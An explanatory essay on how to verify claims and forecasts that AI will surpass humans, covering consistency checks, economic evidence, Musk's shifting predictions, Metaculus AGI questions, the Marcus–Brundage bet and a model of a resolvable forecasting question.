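These checks can find errors, but they can't show that a system's answers are correct. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance will pass a check that the two add up to 100%, but the forecasts are useless. A system that has learned a false theory of bridges may apply it with perfect consistency. Training a system to pass the checks might make it more accurate, or might only make its mistakes consistent with one another.

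Shadow evaluations had a related limit. The AI reviewer that each agent used rejected every draft, and the human reviewers rejected the final papers. This agreement doesn't show that the AI reviewer could recognise good research, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same result. Testing that ability would have required giving it some good research to review.

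An inconsistent answer doesn't refute the across-the-board claim either, because people contradict themselves too. A tester can give people the same pairs and compare how often each contradicts itself, but a system that does so more often may still be closer to the truth on average. Consistency checks are mainly useful in domains where no better evidence exists, because they show the tester where not to trust a system's answers.

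### Does slow economic change refute the claim?

A common objection to claims of superhuman AI is that the economy looks much the same. If a system did nearly all work better than people, firms could make a lot of money by using it, and some would already have done so. The usual reply is that adoption takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. They treat economic statistics as a lagging indicator and built GDPval partly to avoid waiting for them.

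Slow adoption is a good explanation for slow change in the first year or two. Suppose, using invented figures, that slow change in the first year has a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 99% chance if it is false. Seeing slow change should then hardly alter anyone's opinion. But if slow change over ten years has a 10% chance if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, someone who started at even odds should give the claim only a 10% chance after seeing it. The explanation gets weaker every year, and anyone who uses it should say when it will stop applying.

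Markets where buyers can switch to AI quickly also provide better evidence. A hospital may need years to approve a new system, but a client on a freelance platform can switch to AI for the next project. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. If AI could already do nearly all such projects better and more cheaply, we would expect clients to be leaving. RLI gives a simpler explanation than slow adoption for why they haven't, since the best system it tested failed on about 84% of projects.

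Change may also be hard to see because it is gradual. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Employers may not notice a particular month when a job becomes automatable.

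Economic change is weak evidence in either direction. Firms may replace people with a system that does worse work if it is cheap enough, and people could keep their jobs even if AI were better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, if computing is scarce, firms may use it where AI's lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, contrasted the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of this human comparative advantage when it discussed the rise in RLI scores. Employment figures can't separate the two, so testers have to compare AI's work with people's directly to learn which is better.

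## Verify a forecast that AI will surpass humans by a given year

A forecast that AI will surpass humans by a given year is about a system that testers can't yet compare with people. Whoever checks the forecast later has only the forecaster's words to show what was predicted. Forecasting platforms therefore publish resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, before anyone makes a prediction. The best-known forecasts that AI will surpass humans come from interviews and social media posts and have no such rules.

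### Elon Musk's dated predictions

Elon Musk has been predicting when AI will surpass humans since at least 2017. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports his 2017 estimate and a post from September 2026. Boys Who Cried AI, an unofficial archive of predictions, includes a post from March 2024. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an interview from April 2024 and a post from August 2026. NDTV's *Will have AI smarter than any human by year end* (2026) reports the date he gave at Davos in January 2026.

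| When Musk said it | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform humans at everything | About 2030 to 2040 |
| March 2024 | Be smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
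| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Marcus accuses Musk of quietly pushing the date back from 2025 to 2027. In the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026, the date did move by 24 months, but the claim changed too. The August post leaves out manual work and requires AI to beat people at everything they do on a computer, which the earlier wording, "smarter than any one human", may not require. A scorer should therefore judge each statement against its own deadline and not let a newer one replace it.

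Musk's April 2024 forecast is hard to judge because "smarter than any one human" has at least two meanings. If it means better than the best person in every domain, the forecast failed. In October 2025 the best system completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a client's standard, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. If it means a better all-rounder than any individual, nobody can tell whether the forecast came true, because Musk named no domains and no test.

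Musk also did not say who would judge his forecast. *Boys Who Cried AI* marks his 2025 date as wrong, but Musk has since announced that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived, in effect judging his own forecast. According to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*, he wrote in another post that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields", but gave no date.

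He also didn't give a probability, and "probably" could mean 55% or 95%. If the event didn't happen, a 55% forecast would get a Brier score of about 0.30 and a 95% forecast about 0.90, where lower scores are better.

Musk's second forecast, about all humans together, is even less clear. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported for Fortune that Musk expected AI to be smarter than every human on earth within five years. But in the full quotation, Musk said that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans. That compares amounts of computing, so idle processors might count. Testing it also requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Musk said that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year. At tenfold, a thousandfold error in the estimate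 would move the date by three years.

Reports of Musk's Davos talk disagree on the date he gave for AI to pass humanity collectively. NDTV quotes him as saying "2030 or 2031", while Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying 2030. A scorer should use the World Economic Forum's published transcript or the recording. In an interview with The Economist, quoted in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years* (Bersin), Musk again said "around five years". If each new forecast restarts the five years, the deadline never arrives, so a scorer should hold the forecaster to the first version.

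Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. A bet would have forced them to agree on terms. Sceptics also need to define their terms. Marcus (2025) predicted with high confidence that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year. Like Musk's forecast, that prediction depends on an undefined term. His prediction that no single system would solve more than four of ten named tasks is much easier to check.

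### The Metaculus tests for "weakly general AI"

The forecasting website Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. One unified system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
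- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Testers can still run all four tests in some form, though some are less useful than they were. The Loebner competition has ended, but anyone can hire judges and run an equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail.

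A Winograd schema might read, "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long." A person knows that "it" is the ladder, and that "it" would be the van if "long" became "short". The designers hoped that programs couldn't answer from patterns in large collections of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better than anticipated, so a pass no longer shows that a program used more than those patterns. Old SAT papers have been public for years, and models have probably trained on them. The Atari rule limits how long a system may play, but a language model may have read complete guides to the game.

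In February 2026, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School counted three of the four tests as met, leaving only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Those are three different models, but the question requires one system. It is also doubtful whether GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations is equivalent to winning the silver award.

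*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records an earlier Metaculus median of 18 October 2025. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions showed 23 August 2028. Models improved greatly while the date moved later, so the change may reflect how forecasters read the rules more than how they rate AI.

The question could resolve too early if somebody accepted a pooled result like Mollick's, or too late if a system could already pass but nobody had tested it on a video game from 1984.

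Metaculus also asks about the first "general AI system". The tests are harder, and the median forecast on the July list was October 2032. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. Relying on the developers' statement would let a company with a commercial interest settle the question. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" wouldn't qualify, since he didn't refer to the criteria.

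A forecasting question settled by a single judge can be easy to resolve but uninformative. *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* was set to resolve when its creator decided that one AI could do most of the tasks on a private wish list. It has already resolved to a date before 2026, but that result only shows that AI met one person's wishes.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

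In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the best people can do:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies; learn almost any new video game |
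| Experts | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The terms favor Brundage only if he has at least a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, though there were only 54 of them.

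Both men must agree on the bet's judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges assess whether a task was feasible at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. A task can therefore count even if nobody has tried it. This avoids the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the judges may have to guess what a system would have done.

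A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks, and converted the proofs, would have completed seven tasks. To reach the threshold of eight, it would also have to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. If so, Marcus could win the bet even if AI matched ordinary adults and experts at everything else on the list. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* makes the bet sound even harder by describing all ten tasks as requiring AI to equal the best human experts.

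On 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Marcus, one of the bettors, put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". He later thought that Astra might solve one or two, but only the judges can decide the bet. The proof task now looks within reach, since Astra translated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. However, a system must succeed on all 20 papers to pass, and one that succeeded on 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time.

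### Questions that depend on expert opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

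It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance by 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by then. (The figure is approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

A panel's agreement is easy to count but doesn't test the system. An impressive demonstration that covers only a few occupations might persuade every panelist. Panelists might also withhold agreement for years over one obscure occupation, since the definition includes every occupation.

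AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones cites a median date of 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, from answers given in 2023, before the systems in this dispute existed. The survey was designed to collect opinions and has no judge to decide whether the event has happened. A scorer who adopted its wording would have to check every task, and whether machines met the "more cheaply" condition could change with the price of computing.

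### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave an expert panel the job of verifying AGI. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

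The 2030 limit was a sensible fallback because it settled those rights even if the panel never met. The announcement gave no such date for the revenue share. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so a system could have met the definition without the panel being asked to review it. Because verification would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to want a delay.

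The AGI clause appears to have ended. Under the April 2026 terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same wording. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers the clause's end from that phrase and notes that The Verge drew the same conclusion. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. The panel therefore offers no forecast to score, and any forecasting question that relies on such a body risks becoming unresolvable if its founders abolish it.

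### How wording moves the answer by decades

The AI Impacts survey contains the clearest example of wording changing a forecast. Researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions were about what machines could do, not when employers would adopt them. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, yet they are 69 years apart.

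One explanation is that people may think of things a computer might do when asked about "every task", but of nurses, priests and plumbers when asked about "every occupation". A newspaper could accurately report either that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in the 2040s or that they expect it in the next century, depending on which question it cites.

The reference population, the required share of tasks, and the choice between capability and adoption also matter. Even so, articles often place forecasts side by side as if they answered the same question. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* has a table of "AGI timelines" that lists Musk at the end of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at about 50% by 2030, and the forecasting group Samotsvety at about 28% by 2030. Hassabis and Samotsvety may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may have different systems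 in mind. A tester can find out which by giving all the forecasters the same written question.

### Problems that remain when the wording is clear

A capability can exist before the public sees it. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. If a forecast says that AI "will be able to" do something by December 2030, an unreleased system that exists that month might make it true, though the evidence could appear in 2032. The forecast has to specify whether the system must exist, have passed a test or be on sale by the deadline.

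The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity, the point at which humans can no longer predict or control AI progress, only in hindsight. He argues that an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind. This is a good reason to allow time after the deadline before judging the forecast.

It is also harder to show that no system surpasses people than to show that one does. A single system that beats people in every domain makes the forecast true, but to show that the forecast is false, a tester has to find a domain where each existing system loses, including the secret ones. If 30 systems are in contention, the tester needs 30 separate refutations, and a different prompt or harness might overturn any of them. In practice, a question has to resolve "No" when nobody has shown a qualifying system by the deadline, which is reasonable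 as long as people read "No" as "not demonstrated".

Benchmarks often stop being useful before a forecast comes due. ARC Prize expected people to stay more efficient than machines at its games, but this proved wrong within six months of the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Faulty tasks can also make a forecast impossible to satisfy honestly. On SWE-bench Verified, they limit an honest score to about 84%, so no model could honestly meet a forecast that one would score 90% by 2027. If developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, the forecast may never be resolved.

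A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Even five forecasts are a small sample. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports its writer's forecasts of about an 80% chance for each of five AI achievements by the end of the year, so the expected number was four. If the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see three or fewer about 26% of the time.

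Musk has made many forecasts, so his track record can be checked. Morris points out that Musk predicted self-driving Teslas, a flight to Mars and the Cybertruck too early. Those misses are a reason to discount his dates for AI, but Morris chose examples that went wrong. A fair record would include every dated forecast. Musk's successive dates for AI surpassing people also can't count as independent forecasts, because one event would settle most of them.

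### Grade the parts that have come due

A long-range forecast usually implies earlier developments that testers can check first. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others describe step by step how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They graded their own predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later said it was "more like 75%".

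The scenario appeared in April 2025, about 33 months before the end of 2027. If every later event slipped in proportion, those 33 months would become about 51 at 65% of the scenario's pace, with superintelligence arriving in mid-2029, or about 44 at 75%, with superintelligence arriving at the end of 2028.

Comparing the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened is more useful than waiting until 2028 to mark the whole scenario wrong. The comparison shows that the authors were too optimistic about the speed of progress in 2025, but not by a wide margin. It can't show that the remaining steps will happen. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so progress that is slightly slow at first could fall much further behind later, or catch up if the feedback is stronger than expected.

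The percentage also depends on which measures the graders average. If one measure kept up with the scenario completely and another advanced at 30% of the expected pace, the average would be 65%, though neither measure advanced at that pace. The authors deserve credit for publishing a grade that went against them, but an independent grader should repeat the grading with measures and weights fixed beforehand.

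Partial grading can count against cautious forecasters too. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March. The writer had also predicted that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided in the summer that the prediction was wrong, and then looked more closely and found the outcome less clear.

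An ambiguous forecast can be graded right or wrong depending on how it is read. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the forecasts of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, marks him down on a claim about advanced AI staying proprietary. It concedes that the claim is still true if read narrowly, as covering only the very best models, but it uses a broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy conclusions depend on that reading. That is fair for judging his argument, but for scoring the forecast, he should have had to choose the reading in advance.

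Some forecasters already write predictions that others can grade. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will complete software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with a success rate of at least 50%. Khoja names METR's evaluation as a source and allows other public evaluations. These details cover most of what Musk's posts leave out, though the rule doesn't specify how to grade the prediction if two evaluations disagree.

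### Rewrite "AI will surpass humans by 2030"

The sentence doesn't even fix its own deadline, because "by 2030" could mean the start of that year or the end. Here is one version that a panel could settle:

*Will one AI system that exists by 31 December 2030 outperform the median working professional in all ten registered domains of desk work?*

The rest of the question would be a set of rules, published in 2027:

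- The panel has five members with no financial interest in an AI company. People who expect a "Yes" choose two, people who expect a "No" choose two, and those four choose the fifth. All of them name substitutes and receive their fees from money set aside at the start.
- The domains are mathematics, software repair, contract drafting, medical diagnosis from written records, teaching, negotiation, experimental design, translation, planning, and learning unfamiliar games. Each has 40 new half-hour tasks and another 40 in reserve. For the games, the professionals are people who play other games for a living.
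- The baseline is about 150 professionals per domain, working without AI and paid a bonus for good results. If a system truly leads by five points everywhere, that gives it roughly a 90% chance of passing, on the assumptions used earlier for scores and independent tests. It also allows for the stricter threshold needed when five developers enter one system each.
- Each system keeps the same version, harness and settings throughout, and its computing may cost no more than the professional's pay for the same task.
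- A system passes if it has a statistically reliable lead in every domain.
- Testing ends on 30 June 2031, and the panel publishes its verdict by 30 September. A developer with a secret system can enter it if the company deposited a cryptographic hash of the complete system before the deadline.

Under the fallback rules, the panel uses the reserve tasks if a test leaks. If nobody enters, it tests the five strongest publicly available systems. If a domain proves impossible to test, the question is void for a system that won the other nine and "No" for one that lost any of them. If no system qualifies, the answer is "No", with a note that a better system may have existed in secret.

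Hiring 1,500 professionals for 20 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $3 million. That is a lot for a forecasting website but very little for the companies making the claims. The half-hour limit keeps the cost down, but a "Yes" would not show whether AI systems exceed humans on projects that take months.

Forecasters would give dated probabilities for the final question and for smaller trials each December. In these invented forecasts, the same person answers four questions:

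| End of year | One system outperforms professionals in at least | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 of 10 domains | 80% |
| 2028 | 6 of 10 domains | 60% |
| 2029 | 8 of 10 domains | 45% |
| 2030 | All 10 domains | 30% |

Each year, the panel would also publish the system's result in its weakest domain, its cost per task, and its success rate on a fixed set of freelance projects. These figures would not decide the final question, but they would show whether the forecast was on course. If the best system had won only three domains by the end of 2028, this forecaster would have to lower the 30% or explain why not. Anyone who agreed with Musk's August post would have to give a high probability to all ten domains in the first row. A result of four out of ten that December would count heavily against the forecast, almost four years before the final result.
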